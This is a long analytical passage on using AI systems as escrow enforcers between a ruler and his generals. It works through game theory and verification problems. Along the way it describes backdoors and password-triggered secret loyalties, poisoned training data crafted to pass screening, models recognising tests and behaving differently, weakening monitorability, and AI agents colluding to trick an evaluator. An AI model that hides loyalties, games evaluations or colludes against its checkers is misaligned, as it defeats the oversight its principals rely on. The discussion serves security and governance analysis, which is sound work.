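| Paying the council less than usual | The accounts show that revenue has fallen | Money in the revenue account |
| Moving troops into the capital | Six of the nine members agree | Ammunition and codes |
| Enlarging the ruler's guard | Six of the nine members agree | The new guards' pay |
| Dismissing or arresting a member | Six of the other eight agree | His successor's place on the register |

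Suppose the ruler leaves the interior minister in office but transfers his police regiments to a new agency run by the ruler's nephew. The minister complains, and the AI blocks the transfer for ten days while it hears the case. Both sides submit evidence, which the AI checks against payrolls, contracts and recorded orders. It then sends its decision, with reasons, to the ruler and all nine members at the same time. The loser can appeal once, to copies of the AI that took no part in the first hearing.

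If the AI found a breach, it would first undo it, in this case by cancelling the transfer. If the ruler still refused to comply after a week, the AI would stop paying his guard. If he used force against the council, it would cancel his codes, recognise a deputy the council had elected in advance, and open the depots to units that obeyed the deputy. The early steps are easy to reverse if the AI has made a mistake, and they harm the supporters much less than publishing files that would ruin everyone.

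The ruler would need a way to open the depots at once if a neighbour attacked. This emergency rule would be the easiest to abuse, since a false report of an attack would give him the ammunition for a purge.

### Who can change the terms

A ruler who could rewrite the enforcer's instructions on his own would not be bound by them. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, makes this objection to the constitution for Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can change it at any time. The essay compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant policies did not bind his successors.

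A proposal for agreements between states suggests a stricter rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes AI chips with built-in devices that enforce a shared set of rules. The devices would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large fraction of them, approved them with cryptographic signatures.

The council's protection depends heavily on how many members must sign an amendment. Suppose each of the nine members receives 10 a year, and the ruler needs five signatures to amend the agreement. He can offer to take the other four members' 40, give each of his five allies an extra 4, and keep 20 himself. If he needs eight signatures, he can take only one member's 10, which he and his eight allies must share. Requiring all nine signatures would protect everyone, but any member could then block a sensible change until the others paid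 him.

The parties could also forbid amendments while a complaint is pending and make every amendment wait 90 days. This would help with the renegotiation problem in Luo's model, because a frightened council could not sign away a limit on the ruler's power in the week after he broke it.

### Deciding cases the drafters did not foresee

The agreement in the example forbids the ruler to dismiss the interior minister without the council's consent, but it doesn't mention police regiments. If the ruler transferred the minister's regiments to someone else, a fixed trigger that responded only to dismissals would do nothing, even though the minister had lost what made his office worth having. An AI enforcer could consider the rule's purpose and treat the transfer as a dismissal.

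Money offers similar loopholes. A ruler might borrow against next year's oil and claim that a loan isn't revenue. His supporters would get no share of the loan, and next year there would be little oil income to divide. To stop this, the AI would have to recognise the loan as next year's revenue received early, even if nobody had thought of such loans when they signed the agreement.

The AI would need to know what the parties meant by their agreement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that an AI could learn an institution's goals by discussing a wide range of borderline cases with its founders. A ruler and his council could test the enforcer on several hundred invented disputes before signing, and rewrite any term that led to a ruling they disliked. They would then know much more about how it would rule than the parties to an ordinary lawsuit know about their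 judge.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a related design for states, in which AI agents would carry out a government's instructions but refuse any that broke a designated treaty. The agents could interpret the treaty by the ordinary rules of international law, or the parties could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. In an escrow of power, an AI system that ran the army payroll could likewise refuse to pay an illegal militia. Refusing would prevent the breach, which is better for the supporters than punishing it a year later.

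But a ruler could give the forbidden task to another AI system loyal only to him. *Treaty-Following AI* calls such agents "henchmen" and warns that they might break agreements to benefit their principal, even without an explicit order. It cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. The agreement would therefore have to cover every AI system the government used for pay, command or policing, including any the ruler bought later.

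### Keeping an agreement intact

Human institutions change as their members die, forget why they made a rule or come to want something else. Finnveden and colleagues argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could instead pursue the same goals for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

The first step in the argument is that an institution could store its goals as a complete AI system, able to judge new cases, and keep copies in many places. If a few copies became corrupted, the others would outvote them. For example, if each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, most copies in a set of three would be corrupt about 3 times in 10,000, and most in a set of five about once in 100,000.

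Storing an AI system perfectly doesn't prevent it from changing as it learns. An enforcer that had spent ten years dealing with a charming ruler might come to favour him. In a difficult case, the institution could start up copies of the enforcer in its original state and ask them to decide. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

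The fresh copies would know nothing about the past ten years, so whoever briefed them could influence their decision. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several copies the evidence in different orders, letting them discuss it, and taking a majority vote. Less-informed copies could also question the experienced enforcer and raise an alarm if its reasoning had drifted from the original goals. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose an option that was imperfect but safe.

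All this depends mainly on solving the alignment problem, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Majority votes remove random errors, but nine copies of a badly aligned judge would share its faults and might all make the same bad decision.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that alignment is unsolved, but they expect a solution to be feasible with enough time and effort, partly because their institution needs only human-level AI and could use slow, expensive methods to check it. They consider the storage part of the argument solid and are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites documented misbehaviour by AI models as evidence that current training methods do not produce robustly aligned agents. This is a serious objection to giving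 an AI control of an army's ammunition.

The longest-lived institutions described in *AGI and Lock-in* would also need military and economic dominance, so that nobody could overthrow them. An AI enforcer inside one country would not have that protection against a foreign army, or against the ruler if he kept enough soldiers. But a bargain between a ruler and his generals needs to last only a few decades. Error correction and fresh copies would be more than enough for that, provided the original system was sound and the ruler couldn't reach all the copies.

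### From rival states to rival generals

Much of the thinking about AI enforcers concerns parties with no government above them. Leskelä cites a standard theory in which states cannot avoid war indefinitely, mainly because they have no reliable way to commit to peace. A rising power's rival may prefer to fight early, much as the opposition does in Luo's model.

An AI enforcer could change this if both states gave it enough weapons to punish whichever one broke the agreement. Similarly, *AGI and Lock-in* briefly suggests that parties with different values could design AI systems to represent a compromise between them, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. The parties wouldn't need complete confidence in the enforcer, because an imperfect agreement might be better than a war. A weaker state might accept very unequal terms if it expected to be helpless within a few months.

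*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains why states might use technology for this. A trusted third party could inspect their AI programmes and report only whether they were following the rules, but the major powers would struggle to find one they all trusted. The proposed chips are meant to replace that third party.

Leskelä considers a different solution for a world of powerful AI systems that can't read one another's intentions. The systems could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them. Because they would all watch the construction, no single system could easily bias it in secret. The arbitrator would have no goals of its own and would check whether each party's commitments were sincere.

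Even a much more capable arbitrator might fail at this, since, as Leskelä points out, a human can't predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. The arbitrator would also be expensive, and might cost more than the deals it made possible were worth. Cost is a smaller problem when the parties are people and the arbitrator mainly reads accounts and orders. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so running fifty copies all year would have cost about $4.4 million.

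Leskelä's arbitrator only verifies commitments, which makes it easier to accept than one that punishes people. For a ruler's supporters, verification alone would be much like having an AI auditor, because they would still have to punish him themselves. An escrow of power goes further by giving the arbitrator money and weapons.

These schemes are harder to protect inside one country. Two rival states each have their own territory, engineers and computers, so each could keep a copy of the enforcer and neither could switch it off alone. A state that wanted to leave an agreement based on special chips could start making ordinary ones, but this would take long enough to give the others a chance to react. If the enforcer ran in a single data centre at home, a ruler could send troops there in an afternoon. His supporters could keep copies abroad, but the host government would have some influence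 over the bargain.

A single country does have some advantages. The enforcer would need to cover only one treasury and one army, and the parties already know a lot about each other.

### What the enforcer changes in the model

Boix and Svolik's model can illustrate how much an enforcer might help, though the numbers are invented. Let *q* be the probability that the enforcer removes a ruler who breaks the agreement. If nobody else can remove him, *q* takes the place of φ, the probability that a rebellion by cheated allies succeeds. The enforcer controls the revenue account, so it can tell a real crisis from a false one and doesn't punish an honest ruler in bad years. The condition for keeping his promise is the one for visible revenue, with *q* instead of φ:

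δ ≥ μβ / [μβ + π*q*(1 − μβ)].

In the running example, μβ is 0.4 and π is 0.8. If *q* is 0.9, the minimum δ is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.432), or about 0.48. If the ruler has an 80% chance of disabling the enforcer before he cheats, *q* falls to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the minimum δ rises to about 0.82.

| Who can remove a cheating ruler | Chance of removal | Minimum δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allies only | 0.75 | 0.53 |
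| Enforcer only | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Enforcer only, disabled half the time | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Enforcer only, disabled four times in five | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Allies, plus an enforcer disabled four times in five | 0.80 | 0.51 |

When supporters can already see the accounts and rebel, a reliable AI enforcer is only a little better for them, and an unreliable one is much worse. They would be worse off relying on the enforcer alone if the ruler could disable it more than one time in six.

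The last row assumes that the allies can still rebel and that their success doesn't depend on whether the enforcer works, so they would lose little if it failed. By Meng's test, a general who handed over all his ammunition for safekeeping would weaken the restraint on the ruler, because he could no longer help remove him. Supporters should therefore be wary of an escrow that disarms them as well as the ruler.

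Even an enforcer that never failed would only lower the minimum δ to 0.45, because a ruler who cheated would still have the money for a year before he fell. Custody can help more than punishment. Suppose the AI pays three-quarters of the allies' share directly from the revenue account. The ruler can then withhold only the last quarter, so he gains 0.1 by cheating instead of 0.4. With *q* at 0.9, the minimum δ falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.432), or about 0.19. But if he can seize the account, he can take the full 0.4 again.

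### Vague terms and old bargains

An enforcer can use judgement to fill a gap that the parties overlooked, but a gap they left on purpose is much harder to fill. The ruler may think that "a say in senior appointments" means he must listen to the council, while the generals think it means they have a veto. They might sign anyway, each expecting to win the argument later. Fresh copies of the AI can't work out what the two sides jointly intended, because they never agreed on a meaning. The copies could still vote for one reading, but the losing side would then be bound by a term it never accepted.

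Judgement also makes the enforcer less predictable. Anyone can understand a 72-hour timer, but a ruler might not know whether the AI would treat a routine transfer of troops as a breach. He could ask it in advance, but if he asked often enough, he would learn exactly how far he could go without committing a breach.

Other problems appear as the country changes. An agreement to share oil money may be worth little once the oil runs out. A clause that protects the nine original council members may shut out a younger commander who now controls half the army, giving him good reason to attack the whole arrangement. The better the enforcer is at preserving the original terms, the longer such problems can last. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution determined to avoid any change in its values could suppress new ideas and even halt technological progress.

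The parties could make the agreement expire after ten years, but the ruler would then have little reason to keep his promises in the tenth. Knowing this, his supporters might turn against him in the ninth. It would be better to renew a ten-year agreement every year, so that its end was always at least nine years away. If the parties stopped renewing it, they would have years to negotiate a replacement, but if they failed, the same problem would return as the agreement neared its end.

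A ruler may also regret being able to make believable promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could commit itself to limits on its use of powerful AI, and warns that this ability might help adversaries coerce it. A ruler who can't bind himself can refuse his generals' demands on the grounds that his promise would be worthless. Once an escrow exists, the generals can threaten a coup unless he puts more into it. *Demonstrating Restraint* recommends focusing on commitments that meet reasonable demands, such as respect for another country's sovereignty. The equivalent here might be to protect supporters' pay and personal safety and leave most other decisions to the ruler.

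### People still hold the keys

An AI system may have little formal authority over the people around it. SKAI, an AI system, votes on the board of Kazakhstan's state fund but doesn't have custody of the fund's assets, which President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev valued at $96 billion in December 2026. According to Smolina, Tokayev called the fund a symbol of economic inefficiency and ordered the government to draw up reforms within a month. The fund got a new chief executive the same day.

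An AI enforcer with real custody would be harder to ignore, but how much harder would depend on what it held. Money in a foreign bank is probably the safest, because the ruler would have to persuade or deceive the bank to get it. Missiles and drones that need a code are also fairly difficult to misuse, but rifles are easier to take because a sergeant can cut the lock off a depot. Offices may be the hardest to protect, because a dismissed minister has no power if his staff stop answering his calls, even if the enforcer's register still lists him as minister.

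The technicians who maintain the system could have simpler ways to interfere with it, and both sides would need proof that nobody had done so. Even if the AI worked perfectly, it could not remove a ruler without human help. It could cancel his codes, but soldiers who knew his voice might follow him anyway. It would tell every officer at once that the ruler had broken the agreement and which deputy to obey. Whether he fell would then depend on how many officers expected the others to change sides.

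## What rival factions would need to check before trusting the same AI

A ruler who agrees to an AI enforcer will probably have his own engineers build it or choose the supplier, so his generals have good reason to suspect that it would favor him in a dispute. If the generals chose the supplier, the ruler would suspect that it favored them.

Before trusting an AI as the enforcer, rival factions would need to check that it was produced from the data and code they agreed on, and that it isn't secretly loyal to anybody. They would also need to check that the model running today is the one they inspected, that the records it reads are genuine, and that it actually controls the weapons and bank accounts. Finally, they would need to know whether all of this will still be true after the next update. In 2026 engineers can check some of these things fairly well, but nobody can reliably rule out a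 secret loyalty.

### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied an ideal case in which checking is perfect. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Suppose a ruler and a general play it once, with the payoffs below (the ruler's payoff is listed first).

| | General keeps his promise | General breaks it |
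| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruler keeps his promise | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ruler breaks it | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A man who breaks his promise gains 1, and the other loses 2. So both break their promises and get 1 each, although each would have had 2 if both had kept them.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other's code before it acts. The simplest useful program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both men submit this program, both get 2. If the general submits anything else, the ruler's program defects and the general gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair forms what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. It works without a court to enforce it or a second round of play. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the identical-copy program to work by McAfee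 in 1984.

This program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves.

Later researchers found sturdier programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches for a mathematical proof, below a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of this program will cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. Nobody can exploit such a program, because it cooperates only when it has proof that the other side will too.

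*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a different program, which runs its opponent instead of reading it. With a small probability, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies what it does. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. An opponent that always defects would get 3 one time in twenty and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.1, so it would do better to cooperate and get 2.

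### Why large neural networks don't fit

A large neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called weights, which training sets automatically. Anyone who has the weights can read every number, but nobody can work out from them everything the model might do. A program searching for a proof that the enforcer would never favour the ruler would not find one.

Two factions can easily check that their copies of a model are identical, but they learn much less from this than the players in Tennenholtz's game do. Those players can read a short program and see how it treats its own copy. A ruler and a general can't read their model in this way, so even if their copies are identical, both might serve the ruler.

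Simulation looks more promising, because it works on programs that are hard to interpret. A faction could give the enforcer an invented dispute and watch what it does. However, the theory assumes that a program behaves the same way in a simulation as in reality, and a model that can tell the two apart may behave differently.

The games also end after one decision. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes that every program halts, or that a default action applies if it doesn't. An enforcer would run for years and keep meeting new situations. The ruler also isn't a program, so he could submit an honest one and then send soldiers to the data centre.

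Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, since outsiders may be able to question a model but not see its weights. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. This is some evidence that incomplete checks are worth making, although the programs were far simpler than an AI enforcer.

### Training the model twice

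When a company publishes the source code of ordinary software, other people can compile it and check that they get the same program. Rob Wiblin, interviewing the researcher Carl Shulman for 80,000 Hours, suggested doing the same with AI. In this process, called reproducible training, both sides would inspect the training data, train the model from scratch and confirm that they get the same weights.

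In 2026, an engineer can repeat the training of a small model. With a large one, the second run costs about as much as the first, which few organisations could afford. Rounding can also make the two runs give different results, because it makes a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. If a machine keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from left to right, but 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. Thousands of chips working together don't always add in the same order, and the tiny differences grow as training goes on. Engineers can force a fixed order if they accept slower training.

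The other faction could repeat only parts of the training, which takes less computation than repeating all of it. Suppose the builder saves the model at 1,000 points, and the other faction repeats randomly chosen stretches between them. If the builder cheated in 10 stretches, repeating 50 would expose him about 40 percent of the time, and repeating 300 would expose him 97 percent of the time. If he needed to cheat in only one, repeating 300 would expose him 30 percent of the time.

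Even a perfect match would prove only that this data and this code produced this model, and somebody might have hidden something in either one. Shulman told Wiblin that he was being too optimistic, because people have deliberately put vulnerabilities into open-source software that anyone could read. Even a record of every change and every team meeting might not reveal the tampering. Shulman still thinks such records help, because a cheat could slip up in any of them.

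AI tools can help search the code, but they miss things. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of april 2026* (2026), a round-up of research, the best AI auditor scored 0.77 in a test that used 11 sabotaged research codebases. This means it would rate a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than an honest one about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. People working with AI help did slightly worse.

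### Loyalties that stay hidden

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve one group but is disposed to serve another. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) compares such a system to a human spy. Shulman describes how a password could activate the secret loyalty. The model would behave normally until it received an input that nobody would produce by chance, and then it would start serving the other group.

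Suppose the enforcer has made fair decisions for six years. The ruler then sends it a routine budget letter containing an odd six-word phrase, which triggers it to open the depots around the capital to his guard. If each word could be any of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possible phrases. A tester who tried a billion every second for a century would get through about one in 300,000 of them.

Better testing can't fully solve this. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of questioning will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even an inspector with all the weights and training data can't detect the backdoor, because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This stronger result covers models much simpler than an enforcer would need, and proof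 that such backdoors are possible is not evidence that any particular model has one.

The factions could at least prevent either side from choosing the random numbers. Each could seal a number from an agreed range in an envelope. They could then open the envelopes together, add the numbers, wrapping around if the sum exceeds the range, and use the result to start the random number generator. If either side picked its number at random from the full range, the other side couldn't steer the result.

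Inspecting the training data can miss sabotage. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misbehave while passing a screening system similar to one Anthropic uses. They let Claude practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded. The test deliberately favoured Claude, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. But a ruler's engineers could easily have the same advantage if they knew how the council would screen the data. The council would have to keep its screening tool secret from them, even if everything else about the project was open.

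Adding clean data can also make a hidden behaviour stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data meant to teach a trait, with a trigger in every example. In one experiment, the trait was a harmless one, answering in German. The model never answered in German after training on this data alone. When the researchers added clean data, it answered in German 72 percent of the time when the trigger appeared and never when it didn't. In an experiment with a harmful trait, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 7 to 16 percent when the trigger appeared.

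If the ruler and the council compromised by each supplying half of the training data and inspecting the other's half, both halves might pass inspection and still produce a backdoor when combined. An inspector would have to study the model trained on all the data, and would still need to find the input that triggers the backdoor.

Removing a backdoor without finding it is also difficult. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 small models by adjusting their internal activity. One approach that didn't require the trigger worked no better than random adjustments. Another worked better but required the trigger, which a real user wouldn't know. They tested only one family of techniques, so this is limited evidence about what a well-funded laboratory could do.

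Shulman suggests making hidden dispositions harmless instead, for example by having several systems vote. Copies of one model would share its backdoor, so the systems should come from different builders. Suppose the ruler has a 30 percent chance of corrupting each of three models, independently of the others. He would control a majority about 22 percent of the time. If all three had to approve a release of ammunition, he could get it improperly less than 3 percent of the time, but about 66 percent of the time he would control at least one model and could block a release the council wanted.

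The ruler and his generals share an interest in keeping the password from the company that built the model and from foreign governments. Shulman argues that states should want to detect hidden loyalties for their own protection, since otherwise a contractor might be able to take over an army with a code word. A ruler might therefore pay for good detection tools, but he would prefer that his generals not have them.

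### When the model suspects a test

Testing the AI on invented disputes before signing an agreement is less reliable if the model can recognise that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

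A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of the model, which used tools that examine the model's internal activity. The reviewers connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which leaves open whether it made the model more careful, less careful or neither.

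Tests could miss a disloyal enforcer that recognises most of them. Suppose it would favour the ruler in one dispute out of 20. If it can't recognise tests, 100 of them have a more than 99 percent chance of exposing it. If it recognises 96 of them and behaves perfectly in those, only the other four can expose it, and the chance falls to about 19 percent.

The council could disguise its tests by using files from real disputes that the enforcer has never seen, and by continuing to mix them in with the enforcer's normal cases. It could also monitor the enforcer's reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. The council might therefore be able to oversee the enforcer when it signs the agreement, but not the model that replaces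 it five years later.

### Making sure the inspected model is the one running

A ruler who couldn't corrupt the model might let the council inspect it and then run a different one. Engineers can guard against this swap better than against a secret loyalty in the model.

The check starts with a fingerprint, or hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and for a good hash nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Attested hardware then links the fingerprint to a working machine. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the machine's chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates the fingerprint of the loaded software and signs the result with that key. A general could check the signature on his own laptop, using a public key from the manufacturer.

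Companies already sell server processors and AI chips with this feature. But researchers have broken several such systems when they had physical access to the machine, which a ruler could easily get if the data centre was in his capital. Both factions would also have to trust the manufacturer, which might answer to a foreign government. Separate machines in two countries, with chips from different makers, would make tampering harder for the ruler.

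The fingerprint must cover the enforcer's written instructions and what it has stored about earlier cases, as well as the weights, because its decisions depend on all three. If the ruler could add an instruction to give his evidence extra weight, the enforcer might rule unfairly even if the model itself were unbiased. The stored cases change daily, so the factions would need a record of the changes that neither faction could alter alone.

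### Genuine records and working locks

An AI enforcer that works as intended, on a machine nobody has tampered with, can still reach the wrong decision if someone gives it false information. Digital signatures help with part of this. If a foreign bank signs each statement, the factions can verify that the bank sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. If the bank also numbers its statements, the ruler can't remove one unnoticed. But a signature doesn't prove that the contents are true. A quartermaster can sign a false count of rifles, and as of 2026 the factions have no general way to detect that.

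A password would also arrive through the inputs. The council might reduce this danger by having a simple program convert every document into a fixed form, containing only figures, names and dates, before it reaches the enforcer. The ruler would then have fewer places to hide an odd phrase. But the enforcer would also lose details it might need to judge an unusual case, and a ruler could still try to use a particular sequence of figures as the password.

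The controls on weapons and accounts need practical tests. For an account, the council can ask the bank to attempt a small payment without the enforcer's approval and see whether the system rejects it. At the weapons depots, it can have an officer request ammunition without approval on a randomly chosen night. If the ruler had disabled the locks at 3 of 20 depots, testing 5 at random would have about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one.

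These drills show that the ordinary route works, but not that it is the only one, because the ruler wouldn't use a secret override code or a hidden store of ammunition during a drill. Inspectors could look for these, but in a large country, failing to find a hidden store is weak evidence that none exists.

### Updates that reopen every question

Engineers would have to keep changing any enforcer that ran for decades, to fix security flaws, replace old chips and adapt it to new weapons and new kinds of financial fraud. Each change could invalidate an earlier check, so a careful council would repeat the relevant tests every time. But an attacker who had found a flaw could use it while the council tested the fix.

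Split keys would prevent either faction from installing an update alone, much as a bank's safe-deposit box opens only when the customer and the bank both use their keys. Cryptographers can divide a digital key among several people so that a set number of them must cooperate to produce a valid signature, and the machine would refuse any update without one. The technique works well in 2026, but it proves only that enough keyholders approved the update, and they may have misunderstood it.

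Replacing the model itself is the hardest update to check, especially if AI systems do much of the work. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could direct his AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and how that generation could do the same to its successors. An enforcer that was secretly loyal to the ruler might also help design a replacement with the same loyalty, so the council would want people and systems unconnected to the old enforcer to build the new one.

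### Engineers and models from each faction

Shulman thinks checking a shared AI would be fairly easy if everyone understood AI well, because each party could train its own adviser. It is hardest when one side is far ahead in AI. The stronger side may refuse to hand over its model, since the model gives it much of its bargaining power, and the weaker side may not know what to look for. He compares this with Russia or China buying Microsoft Windows. Their security agencies can search it for flaws and stop using it if they find a deliberate one, but they can't find every flaw.

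Part of his answer is that each faction should have people it trusts among those who build, train and audit the model. American conservatives, for example, might more readily believe an AI model if they knew their political opponents hadn't made it. He also points out that the US body overseeing election finance includes members of both parties, because neither party would trust a body run by the other.

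For the general, this would mean having his own engineer present from the first day. An engineer who arrives at the end gets a finished file and whatever records the ruler's staff chose to keep. One who was there throughout may have seen a colleague add data late at night, or may know that an awkward test result has disappeared. But the ruler could bribe this engineer or threaten his family, and inside a dictatorship he has more ways to do so than a foreign government would. Several engineers, some with families abroad, would be harder to control.

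Shulman's other suggestion is to let the weaker side's AI cross-examine the stronger side's. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so a weaker model might follow a stronger model's reasoning, request evidence and expose contradictions even if it couldn't have solved the problem itself.

Suppose the enforcer reports that revenue has fallen by 30 percent, and the council has only an older model to check the claim. The council could use the older model to ask which oil shipments had fallen and request the bank's signed statements for them. It could also use the model to ask separate copies of the enforcer the same question in different words and compare the answers. To make lying harder, the factions could require the enforcer to commit to its method before seeing the accounts, much as scientists register a hypothesis before an experiment.

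Shulman mentions a related experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which researchers had GPT-4 try to hide backdoors in computer programs and tested ways to stop it. They made some progress, but some backdoors still got through. Shulman claims only that cross-examination could narrow the gap on some important questions. Cross-examination suits claims that can be checked against evidence, such as a revenue figure. It is much less useful for finding a secret loyalty, because a model could answer many questions truthfully and still change sides when it received the password.

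The two models might also collude. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between programs as a danger when one is supposed to check the other. They cite reports that AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for others. Since more transparency led to more cooperation in the paper's experiments, the factions might want to limit how much the two models know about each other. This conflicts with the weaker side's wish to learn as much as possible about the enforcer.

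### What a technically weak faction could do for itself

Few generals employ AI researchers, so the table shows what a council could do with a few ordinary engineers, some commercial AI models and the access the agreement gave it.

| Question | What the council could do itself | What it would have to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agreed data and code produce the model? | Keep fingerprints of the files, supply half of the random number and choose which stretches to repeat | Whoever repeats the training, and the data itself |
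| Is the model secretly loyal? | Test it on old disputes | Nearly everything |
| Is the inspected model running? | Check the chip's signature | The chip's manufacturer, and the building's security |
| Are the records genuine? | Compare them with its members' own pay, staff and troops | Cash payments and spoken orders |
| Do weapons and accounts obey? | Hold surprise drills | That the ruler has no other route |
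| Do updates preserve all this? | Withhold its part of the key | The experts who explain the update |

A weak faction has an advantage in checking the records. A general knows how many men he commands and whether their pay arrived, and a finance minister knows which loans he signed. If each member checked the enforcer's entries about his own department, the faction could catch many false ones without knowing anything about neural networks.

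They could also give the enforcer's evidence to several AI models from companies in rival countries. Shulman thinks that agreement among systems built by people with opposed interests would be convincing even to someone who couldn't inspect any of them. The models might make similar mistakes because they learned from much the same text, but the ruler would have trouble secretly corrupting all of them. This would test a particular ruling, but not how the enforcer would behave during a coup.

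Because the council couldn't check the enforcer's loyalty, it should give the enforcer only powers that would do limited harm if the enforcer turned out to serve the ruler. An enforcer that can only delay payments from a foreign account is safer than one that can open the depots.

A share of the update key is useful even to a general who can't read code. He can refuse to sign until an engineer he trusts has examined the change, and the ruler can't install the change without enough signatures. This protects the general only as long as the engineer is competent, honest and free from the ruler's control.

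## Whether those who maintain the enforcer become the real rulers

A general who relies on an engineer to examine every update gives that engineer some power over him, and a ruler who depends on a foreign company for chips gives that company some power over him too. If the engineer or the company could secretly give the AI enforcer orders, the ruler and his supporters would depend on the mercy of whoever gave those orders instead of on each other's.

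Most technicians would find it hard to rule a country by controlling the enforcer. An engineer who seized it could cut off the pay of the ruler's guards, but they could arrest him the same day. The more likely danger is that someone who already has soldiers, such as the ruler or an ambitious general, bribes or threatens an engineer to gain control of the enforcer.

### Who could command it and who could only stop it

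Suppose the enforcer controls the state's revenue account, the codes for the ammunition depots and the register of senior posts. The table shows what the enforcer's maintainers could do on their own.

| Who | Command it | Stop it | Delay its repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers who write updates | Only if they can install a change alone | Only if they can install a change alone | Yes |
| Reviewers who approve updates | No | No | Yes, by rejecting them |
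| Holders of the update keys | No, because someone else writes the updates | No | Yes, by refusing to sign |
| Company that trained the model | Only through a hidden loyalty | Only through a hidden fault | Yes, by withholding the next version |
| Chip supplier | Only through a flaw hidden in the chips | Only through a flaw hidden in the chips | Yes, by refusing to sell replacements |
| Data centre staff | Only by breaking the chips' protection | Yes, by unplugging it | Yes |
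| Power company | No | Yes, once the generators run out of fuel | Yes |

An engineer and enough key holders could together command the enforcer, so the parties shouldn't let one person hire both. A second copy at another site would prevent the data centre staff or the power company from stopping the enforcer by shutting down one building.

How much anyone gains by stopping the enforcer depends on what happens to what it controls. If ammunition depots unlock when it goes down, a ruler could get ammunition for a purge just by bribing an electrician. If they stay locked, an electrician working for a foreign power could leave the garrison without ammunition during an invasion. Money is easier to handle, because the bank could hold the revenue until the enforcer was running again. That would hurt both sides, so neither would have much reason to pay for a stoppage.

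### A guard strong enough to remove the ruler

Rulers had this problem long before computers. Political scientists call it the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him. In AD 193, for example, Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered Pertinax, the emperor it was supposed to protect, and auctioned his throne.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, dispute the usual conclusion that a ruler is at greatest risk of a coup when an outside threat forces him to strengthen his army. They reason that a general who seizes power must then face the same threat himself.

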